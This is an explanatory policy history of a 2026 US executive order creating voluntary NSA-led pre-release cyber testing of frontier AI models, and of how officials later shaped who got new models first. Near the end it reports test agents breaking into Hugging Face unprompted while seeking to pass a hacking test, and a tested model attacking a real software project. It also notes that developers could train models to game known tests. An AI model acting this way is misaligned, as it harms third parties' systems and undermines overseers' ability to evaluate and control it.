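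Sacks raised several objections, and unnamed officials told the Post how they had answered them. He said the review would hold up small updates to existing models. The drafters replied that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates would not have to wait. He also feared that a later president could make the voluntary process mandatory, and they replied that the order would not bind a later president anyway. They were right about the law, since a successor can revoke an order or write a stricter one, as Trump and Biden had both shown. But a successor would find it easier to tighten a system that already had staff, secret tests and a habit of cooperation than to build one.

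Both sides cited competition with China. Sacks argued that reviews could slow American companies so much that they would lose the race. Some officials argued that without reviews, China could use new American models to attack the United States. Trump publicly took up Sacks's argument, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

The two arguments concern different kinds of delay. A 90-day review postpones sales and feedback from users, but the developer can train its next model in the meantime, so the technology need not slow down by 90 days. Even so, with downloadable Chinese models only some months behind, a three-month wait would take up a good part of the time in which American customers could buy a better model. The drafters could answer that the same short gap made it more urgent to give defenders early access.

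### How 90 days became 30

Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Cairncross revived the order within days, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which relied on unnamed officials and other people familiar with the talks. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that their models were only getting more powerful and that it could not put off a decision forever. Aides worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved the new version that night and signed it the next day.

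According to WIRED, Bessent also wanted the order settled because he hoped to explore a similar arrangement with China, and those talks were on hold until the administration agreed on its own policy.

Trump's supporters were also pressing him in the other direction. In the week of the cancelled ceremony, more than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. The institute's choice of questions may have raised those figures, but there was still a gap between Trump's voters and his donors that Wiles could use.

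The main change was the reduction from 90 days to 30. WIRED's sources said there were few others of substance, and Lennett's comparison of the texts supports them. In Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), a source said that Sacks had secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary, and that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for the ban on mandatory licensing. But the May draft already contained the ban and made the framework voluntary, so if Sacks won those two points, he did so before he stopped the ceremony.

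Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer", because companies could now take part without delaying a release. In the post quoted by NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, he added that participants in the talks had agreed to apply the order only to models with a marked jump in cyber ability, such as Mythos, and not to updates such as the one from Opus 4.7 to 4.8. Anthropic welcomed the order. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought officials would use the order's "fiction of 'voluntarism'" to gain control over much more than security.

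### How companies can push back

The companies had leverage because a voluntary review fails if developers stay away. Trump gave his approval once he felt that enough of the industry would accept 30 days. A company fighting a statute has to persuade Congress or a court, but here a few people, one of whom no longer worked full-time in the White House, only had to persuade the president. They could do that in a day, after officials from several agencies had spent weeks on the text.

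But companies that rely on their influence with the president can lose it as quickly as they gain it. The opponents delayed the order by only twelve days. They could not claim to speak for the whole industry, because Anthropic and OpenAI wanted an order, and the support of large developers gave Wiles and Bessent a good answer to the charge that it would cripple American AI. The opponents did get the review period cut by two-thirds, though it was still about twice as long as companies had reportedly asked for.

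The limit Sacks described is less secure because he based it on what participants had agreed in discussion, while the order left the threshold for covered models to a classified process. A developer that thinks officials have set the threshold too low can complain or decline to take part, but it can't easily show that they're wrong.

This kind of bargaining also works only when officials are asking for cooperation, whereas the Commerce Department's export letter to Anthropic, ten days after the signing, was an order.

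## What the executive order of June 2026 says

Executive Order 14409 fills three pages of the Federal Register and gives instructions only to federal agencies and officials. Section 2 deals with the defence of government and other important computer systems, section 3 with frontier models, and section 4 with criminal prosecutions. The other two sections contain a policy statement and standard legal provisions.

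In the June order, Trump cited no specific statute, only his general authority under "the Constitution and the laws". The order therefore places no duties on private companies, unlike Biden's 2023 order.

### Which models count, and who decides

Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks under section 3 of the order. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, which was to act through NIST.

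The agencies' first task, under section 3(a), was to develop a classified process for testing how good AI models are at advanced cyber work. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The order does not define the term any further, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out. It gives no score, list of abilities or minimum size. Under Biden's order, a developer could work out before training whether its model would pass the computing threshold. Under Trump's order, the developer has to test the finished or partly finished model, and only the government knows what result counts. The newer approach addresses the cybersecurity risk better because it measures hacking ability directly.

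Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations thought this definition would be the hardest part of the order to carry out. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen), he argued that a model can look unremarkable when tested alone but become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other software and real systems. AISLE's experiments with small models also suggest this. Officials will miss such models if they set the threshold too high, and will overload the few people who can run the tests if they set it too low.

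The director of the NSA makes the decision. He has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of CISA, along with other defence officials where appropriate, but he does not need their agreement. Commerce and NIST have a say in designing the tests, but he does not have to consult them on the decision, although NIST's CAISI had been testing models for two years.

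The order's wording leaves some doubt about what the director decides. It tells the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the director, which could mean that he only sets the threshold. Most readers think he also decides whether each model passes it. Rosen and O'Brien read the order this way in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so developers are not guaranteed to see their own results.

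### Early access and trusted partners

The second task, in section 3(b), was to design a voluntary framework together with AI developers. It was to let a developer do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"; and
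3. work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

Each step is optional, so a developer could ask whether its model is covered and then decline to provide access. If it does provide access, the government has to accept conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, which the agencies had to detail in the framework. The conditions protect trade secrets and also address a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could become a target.

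The order does not say what happens if testers find a serious problem. Testers cannot extend the 30 days or stop the release, and the order does not require the developer to fix the problem first. Theo Bearman, a contributor to Rosen and O'Brien's collection, wanted the framework to set out how companies should act on the findings.

The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners beyond the aims of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Being chosen could be worth a lot of money, because a security firm that gets a new model weeks before its competitors can fix its own products first and sell the service to others. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expected that this could create a tiered market in which some companies regularly get the best models early.

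Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Licensing requires a company to get permission to operate or sell, and preclearance requires approval before each release. An official therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for delaying a model's release.

Section 3(c) only rules out section 3 as a source of authority to mandate licensing or permits, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. Some readers missed these limits. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), a set of reactions published by the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, Matt Petit wrote that the clause prohibits agencies from mandating code audits, licensing or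 permits, but it does not mention audits and prohibits nothing. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic ten days later relied on export-control law, so it did not conflict with the wording of section 3(c), even if it conflicted with the spirit.

Section 5 also says that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If an agency leaked a developer's secrets, for example, the developer would have to sue under a contract or another law.

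### When the 30 days run

As with the May draft, much of the coverage got the timing wrong. The Associated Press story *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting of top AI* (O'Brien, 2026) described vetting for up to a month before a model's public release, and the Atlantic Council's introduction to its experts' reactions made the same mistake. Under section 3(b), the 30 days come before release to other trusted partners, and the word "other" suggests that the government is the first. The public usually gets a model later than these partners, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) explained, and the order sets no length for the partner stage, so the whole process can take longer than 30 days.

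Suppose a company plans to give a new model to partners on 1 October 2026 and to the public on 1 November. The government could have access from 1 September, 30 days before the partners and 61 days before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, the government's access would begin on 2 October, a day after the partners'.

| Date | If Larkspur takes part | If Larkspur declines |
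|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | It asks whether the model is covered. If the answer is no, the process ends. | It does not ask, and the NSA cannot test the unreleased model without its help. |
| 1 September | It gives agencies access under the agreed conditions. | It keeps the model to itself. |
| During September | Agencies test the model and can prepare defences. Larkspur and officials choose the partners. | Larkspur chooses its own partners. |
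| 1 October | The partners get the model and start looking for flaws. | The partners get the model on the same day. |
| 1 November | Larkspur releases the model to the public. | Larkspur releases the model to the public, and the NSA can test that version. |

Taking part need not delay Larkspur if the model is ready by 1 September. If it is not ready until 20 September, a full 30-day review would push the partners' access back from 1 October to 20 October. But 30 days is a maximum, so the government could agree to an 11-day review that ends by 1 October.

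Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's part in the system. They cannot stop the agency from benchmarking a model it can obtain, or from deciding that the model passes the threshold. But the order does not let the NSA demand an unreleased model, and a developer that has declined to take part does not have to act on the label.

The order sets no penalty for companies that decline to take part. However, the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warned that these companies could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early help from federal cybersecurity programmes or becoming trusted partners for other developers' models.

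Some specialists doubted that 30 days would be enough. Raul Brens Jr. of the Atlantic Council observed that Washington had taken about two months to organise a response to Mythos, and Bearman wrote that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. The partner stage gives defenders more time to make repairs, which in Larkspur's case would be all of October, but it does not help testers who discover on 30 September that they need another month.

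### Federal systems and criminal law

Section 2 contains the instructions that agencies could start carrying out without any developer's help. Most were due within 30 days, by 2 July:

- The Defense Department and the committee that oversees national security systems had to give priority to defending their networks. These systems include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).
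- CISA had to issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian agencies' systems and expand federal services that use AI for defence. It also had to help agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.
- The Treasury had to form the vulnerability clearinghouse.
- The Office of Management and Budget had to look for existing grant money for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities.

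The government's personnel office had until 1 August to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

CISA acted quickly, issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June. The directive requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws fast and put off less dangerous ones (CISA, 2026). Agencies rank a flaw by whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. A flaw that is bad on all four counts must be fixed within three days (Smith, 2026). Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December, to meet the new deadlines.

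CISA linked the directive to AI's effect on the number of flaws found and the time available to repair them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. CISA had probably prepared most of the directive before Trump signed the order, since eight days is very little time to write a rule for the whole civilian government. The directive does not bind contractors directly, but *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explained that agencies have to check that their contracts let them meet its deadlines.

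Trump provided no new money for these measures. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in the next budget. Sara Ann Brackett of the Atlantic Council thought the clearinghouse would add confusion, because CISA and NIST already duplicated some of each other's vulnerability work and NIST's national database had a record backlog. Her colleague Safa Shahwan Edwards pointed out that small organisations may lack the staff to use a frontier model even if someone gives them one.

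Under section 4, the Attorney General must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. Prosecutors are to use existing laws against identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. Trump created no new offence, and could not have done so by executive order.

The order specifically covers the use of AI agents to obtain data unlawfully, which caught the attention of companies that use agents for ordinary business. Ropes & Gray advised them to check what their agents can access, but noted that the Supreme Court had interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Under that decision, someone who is allowed to open a file does not break this law just by using its contents for a forbidden purpose. It is less clear how the law applies when an agent breaks into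 a system nobody told it to attack. The law's main offences require a person to gain access intentionally, and the order does not address who, if anyone, would be responsible.

### Would "voluntary" work as mandatory?

Critics disagreed about whether the order went too far or not far enough. Ropes & Gray argued that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, courts, customers and officials tend to judge everyone by it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) went further and called the system de facto licensing.

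Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute supported a voluntary process but told the Associated Press that the NSA director's discretion was a "dangerous precedent". He feared that the government could use that discretion against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Warner, who supported testing led by the NSA, said he would watch for attempts to use it to make companies change their products or terms of service for partisan ends.

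The White House replied on social media on the day of the signing that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". That reply addressed how many models the government would review, not whether a developer could refuse. Section 3(c) is a better answer to the concern about refusal. So is the fact, noted by Will LaRivee of the Atlantic Council, that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already tested their models for cyber risks. Matthew Ferren, Nguyen's co-author, expected the leading American developers to take part, if only to avoid stricter rules.

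Tess deBlanc-Knowles, also of the Atlantic Council, had the opposite worry, that a developer might rush a model to market instead of waiting. Both outcomes are possible because developers depend on the government to different degrees. A developer that sells to federal agencies will find it hard to refuse, but a foreign company with no federal customers can easily do so. Ropes & Gray thought such a company might also hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American spy agency.

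Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, asked about powers outside the order in a letter of 4 August, published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). They asked which laws officials relied on when they sought changes to a model while raising the possibility of export controls. The June order provides no appeal, and the senators also asked how a company could appeal or present its own evidence.

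### A threshold that nobody outside can check

Steven Tiell of the Atlantic Council objected that Congress, state governments and infrastructure operators would have to act on assessments they "cannot independently verify". Federal agencies usually publish a proposed standard and invite comments, which lets outsiders point out mistakes, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini expected the NSA's decision-making to work more like a classified intelligence function.

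There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Published tasks would show foreign intelligence services which attack methods the NSA considers important, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on those tasks. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council added that measuring how well models attack would give the United States an intelligence advantage over time. But these reasons apply less to a general description of the threshold, and hardly at all to the rules for choosing partners. The order did not classify the voluntary framework, yet the White House did not publish it when the agencies finished it in August. An official told Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

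Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch errors. As a compromise, Liu suggested that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as assessors, because they have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and the agencies would still make the final decisions. Liu accepted that an extra assessor would take time and resources. With only 30 days available, the added time could be a serious problem unless the assessors reviewed the tests in advance instead of reviewing each model in turn.

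### Had Trump restored what he scrapped?

In a statement from his office, *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), Senator Mark Warner said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He called the order a rehash of Biden's 2023 order and of bills from both parties. His committee had included NSA-led testing in its intelligence bills three years in a row, and he said Trump's allies had blocked it in 2024 and 2025. He also complained that the order could not make up for the years spent weakening CISA and programmes for sharing threat information.

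In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House contrasted Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's cooperation with industry. The two presidents' orders have overlapping aims, and the Congressional Research Service also found similar tasks in them. But Biden required developers to report their test results, while Trump asks them to let the government run its own tests. Officials could learn more about a model this way if its developer agrees, but they learn nothing if it refuses. Trump's order more closely resembles the voluntary testing promises that Biden obtained from leading developers in 2023, a precedent that Levi and colleagues pointed out.

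### Why only cyber risk?

A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Bearman wanted the definition to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as models that can speed up AI research on their own. Nitansha Bansal of the Atlantic Council defended the narrower focus, arguing that cyber risks are more immediate and bear directly on national security. CAISI's separate agreements with developers also covered biological and chemical risks, but deBlanc-Knowles warned that a second testing system could leave companies unsure which agency to work with.

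The order has gaps even on cyber risk. Joe O'Brien, who co-wrote the think tank's collection, noted that companies use their most capable models internally long before release and never release some of them. A developer could ask the NSA about such a model, but the order counts the 30 days back from a planned release to partners, so it sets no date for a model with no planned release.

The order does not direct any agency to help developers protect their model weights from theft or contain their agents during tests. Trump partly addressed theft three days later in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, in which he told defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI technologies.

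## How the government gained a say over who gets new models: July to December 2026

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 in late June 2026, more than a month before the agencies had to finish the voluntary review framework that President Trump had ordered. Officials wanted to check the model before its release but had no agreed process for doing so. They worked one out with OpenAI as they went, which gave them a say over which customers got the model first.

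### The GPT-5.6 request

Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one that handles science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

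Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. But Kevin Hassett said in April that Anthropic had agreed to hold back Mythos Preview until officials were ready. If he was right, OpenAI's case was the second.

OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 companies. According to The Information, Altman told employees about the plan on 24 June. The same day he spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government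 had, in Axios' words, "tested and approved" the model.

The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the first customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list. But according to The Decoder, Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

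OpenAI's own test results partly support the officials' concern. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, while producing only about a third as much text. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI therefore judged that the model had not reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety policy.

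The restriction also covered two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which the public could already use, so "Mythos-like" capability doesn't obviously explain why Terra was restricted. But OpenAI also reported that all three versions got better at cyber tasks when they had more time to reason, and officials may have preferred to treat the family as one release.

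CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI announced the launch date that night and released all three versions on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. The limited preview had lasted 13 days.

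A White House official rejected the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

GPT-5.6's release roughly followed the sequence in the June order, even though the framework did not yet exist. Officials had the model for about a month, partners had it for 13 days, and then the public got it. Under the order, developers and officials choose the partners together, but by most accounts officials had the final word on the partners for GPT-5.6.

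OpenAI gave two explanations for the slow start. In its announcement, it linked the phased release partly to uncertainty about how people might use a much more capable model. Altman wrote on social media that the phased release was "bad news" and that the company had planned an open launch. His account better fits the rest of the announcement, where OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders.

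OpenAI said it accepted the limits because this was the best way to release the model broadly within weeks. It called its decision voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's situation. But OpenAI evidently thought that refusing might delay the model longer than cooperating would.

The company could see what was happening to Anthropic, its main competitor. The day after the preview began, Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that Lutnick had allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some users, while its sister model, Fable 5, stayed off the market. For a few days at the end of June, customers of both companies were waiting for officials to let them use the newest models.

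### Who chooses the early users

Anthropic and OpenAI had set the admission rules for their own restricted access programmes. On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were taking over decisions about which organisations got new frontier models, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases. CNBC also reported, citing one person, that a new clearinghouse for software flaws, called Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could have new models.

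A White House official repeated that the government does not approve releases, that testing and meetings were voluntary, and that companies decided the timing and scope. But officials can strongly influence the list of who gets a model without having the legal power to approve it, and OpenAI had just let them do so.

Other outlets repeated the claim in stronger terms. The next day, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) carried a summary stating that the partner lists of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak "now require government approval". But CNBC's source had described what would happen in future, and the White House had denied giving approvals at all.

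Anthropic's own public announcement of Mythos 5.1, in September, is better evidence of the government's influence. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to add more partners at home and abroad. This suggests that the company did not feel free to add foreign partners by itself, though it doesn't show whether officials approved each partner.

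The companies kept running their programmes, though CNBC had written that the government's moves left the programmes' future in doubt. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI said that a group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber functions first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, the company's tier for approved defenders. The companies still did most of the checking of users, and the government seems to have had the most influence over who got each model first.

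Security firms that don't get early access to a new model lose ground to competitors that do. This is more serious when the government decides who gets access than when a developer does so for commercial reasons, because the government is also a large customer and regulates many of the companies involved.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who had got the review period shortened, objected to the whole approach. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, arguing that other countries would not follow American rules. OpenAI had just lost 13 days, however, far fewer than the 90 in the draft order he had opposed in May.

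### The review framework

A White House official told reporters on 3 August that the agencies had finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor reported on 4 August that those three companies and Meta had not seen the details. The most likely explanation is that the three had read a draft but not the final text, though neither outlet said so.

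That day, White House staff went through the framework with the industry. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies due to attend and said the Office of the National Cyber Director would host the meeting. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) added Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that staff from the chip maker Nvidia also took part.

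Few details of the framework are public. The tests and threshold are classified, and outsiders have not seen the terms on which agencies must protect a developer's secrets. Semafor reported that people expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, which would give developers such as OpenAI some idea of what it would involve.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the most substantial leak in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Three people familiar with the policy said that the framework would focus on the top models from American developers and would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. The article noted that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones, but CNBC's description of Kimi K3 suggests that the gap was already small.

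There is a practical case for the exemption. A Chinese developer is unlikely to give an unreleased model to American intelligence agencies, and once it publishes the weights, the NSA can download and test the model like anyone else. A review would also burden small companies that release open models for little or no money.

But an early review would be most useful for these models, because their developers can't withdraw them if testers find a dangerous ability after release. The exemption makes sense for models well below the threshold, but becomes harder to defend as open models approach it. An American company that publishes a very capable model could do as much damage by accident as one that sells access to a similar model.

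Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, met Lutnick and Trump the week before the August meeting. The people who described the framework did not say he influenced the exemption, and the text may have been final by then.

Axios reported on 4 August that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would see the details. The June order does not require publication. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed the basic questions that were still open, including which models it covered, who had read it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

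In early September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to release the AI review framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The groups argued that secrecy benefits the largest developers, which can plan a release around rules that their smaller competitors have never seen. In August, Nolan (2026) had reported similar complaints from smaller labs.

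Officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. Developers of open-weight models don't need to prepare for a review if the framework exempts those models, but only anonymous sources have said that it does. A small company with a closed model is worse off, because it might spend months training the model and only then learn that the framework covers it and what the government wants from the company.

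The public record doesn't make clear which models have gone through the framework since August. The obvious candidates are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, the most capable public models from the three companies that commented on the draft. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, contains the company's own assessment of whether the model's cyber abilities are critical. This assessment can't substitute for the government's, because the NSA may use different tests and a different threshold.

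### The request about British testers

In September the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, as it had with GPT-5.6. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, citing a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day.

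The senior official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, because the developers were "American companies". The official described this as the policy for every new frontier model.

The reasoning makes sense if a new model can find flaws in American government networks that older ones missed. Every other organisation with access could learn of those flaws or let the model leak, so agencies would want to fix them first. The institute also had a containment failure in July, when a model it was testing attacked a real software project. But Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, and its agencies already receive some of the most sensitive American intelligence. The institute also tests models on simulated networks, rather than looking for weaknesses in real ones such as the Pentagon's.

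The claim that this had always been the policy is harder to assess. The British institute published detailed results for Mythos Preview soon after the model's announcement in April, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to both CAISI and the institute that month. Officials may have had the American tests done first each time without anyone mentioning it. If so, the September request only made an existing practice public.

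Anthropic appears to have complied. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company did not give Mythos 5.1 to the institute, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. British testing is voluntary too, so the institute had no legal right to the model.

The institute still has some access to American models. By 1 December it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed all 12 tests in the institute's most difficult simulation, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that officials had wanted to hold back in June, failed all of them. The results came two weeks after OpenAI published the system card, so it is unclear whether British testers had the model before its release. If they did not, the institute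 could warn the public but could not help OpenAI fix problems before launch.

### Is this licensing in effect?

The review process is not strictly licensing, because developers can legally release a model without a review. Just Security, a legal forum, argued that the administration could not lawfully have used the June order to create a mandatory system, because the order did not rely on a statute that would allow one. Just Security expected courts to block any attempt.

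Critics reply that officials have got the same result without a legal requirement. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, called the system "de facto involuntary licensing" in a 26 June post, *What Should Be Done* (2026). The liberal Center for American Progress agreed in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner. Conner conceded that no single step amounted to licensing and that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. He objected mainly to the combination of export controls, requests and secret rules.

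The cases that became public differ in how much pressure officials applied:

| Model | What officials did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Required a licence for foreign access, under export-control law | Switched both off until Commerce relented |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | Asked for a limited preview and tested the model | Started with about 20 approved companies and released it after 13 days |
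| Mythos 5.1, September | Asked for American tests before British ones | Kept it from the British institute |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No known request | OpenAI decided not to release it |

The last case suggests that the government may not be behind every delay. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Developers have their own reasons to delay a risky model, including avoiding lawsuits and embarrassing failures, and they may sometimes agree with officials.

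The release of GPT-5.6 is the strongest evidence for the critics. Altman said the company had planned an open launch, the government asked for something else, and the broad release came only after more testing and meetings with officials. The White House was right that OpenAI did not legally need permission, but OpenAI acted as if it did. The White House's broader claim, that release decisions rest entirely with the companies, was untrue of Anthropic for most of June.

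The June order sets no penalty, so the pressure on companies depends on what they think officials will do if they refuse. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 only a few days after its release, and the model did not return until 1 July (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*). Losing a flagship product for almost three weeks just after launch would hurt most companies. A developer with federal customers also has to consider the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which an appeals court upheld in September. Conner called the export controls an implicit threat to every future frontier model.

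The best-known report of a refusal is Sacks's account of Anthropic's dispute with officials before the June export letter. The public does not know whether any developer has turned down a review under the framework. A refusal could easily go unnoticed, because officials have not said which companies they invited, and neither side gains much from announcing it.

In some ways the present arrangement is worse for developers than a licensing law would be. An agency that issues licences usually has to publish its criteria, give reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal, but a developer that gets an informal request has no formal decision to challenge. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that nobody, including officials, knew what a company had to do to satisfy the government. The framework may since have made this clear to its participants.

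Requests do have the advantage of being quicker to make and withdraw than laws. Officials agreed on limits for GPT-5.6 within days and dropped them within two weeks, which Congress could hardly have done. But requests also let officials treat similar companies differently without explaining why. Conner imagined an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under the present secrecy an outsider would struggle to find out if it did.

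Outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-5.6 restriction was worthwhile. The preview probably prevented some harm if CAISI found a serious weakness during those 13 days and OpenAI fixed it. If the tests found nothing new, thousands of defenders waited two weeks for little benefit. The Cato Institute (2026) made a related point in August, arguing that a hidden framework does not help people work out why a model failed after its release, for example because someone had implemented it badly.

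CAISI might once have filled part of this gap, since it used to publish reports on models it had reviewed. In June, administration officials told it to pause those reports while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause made the British institute's published tests more valuable to Americans. Three months later, US officials asked developers to keep new models from the British institute until the officials had done their own tests.

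## When test agents broke into real systems: July to October 2026

American officials tested GPT-5.6 before its release to find out what outsiders might do with it. On 11 July 2026, two days after the public release, agents running on that model and on an unreleased OpenAI model were breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test of hacking ability, and they attacked Hugging Face, without any human telling them to, while looking for a way to pass the test.

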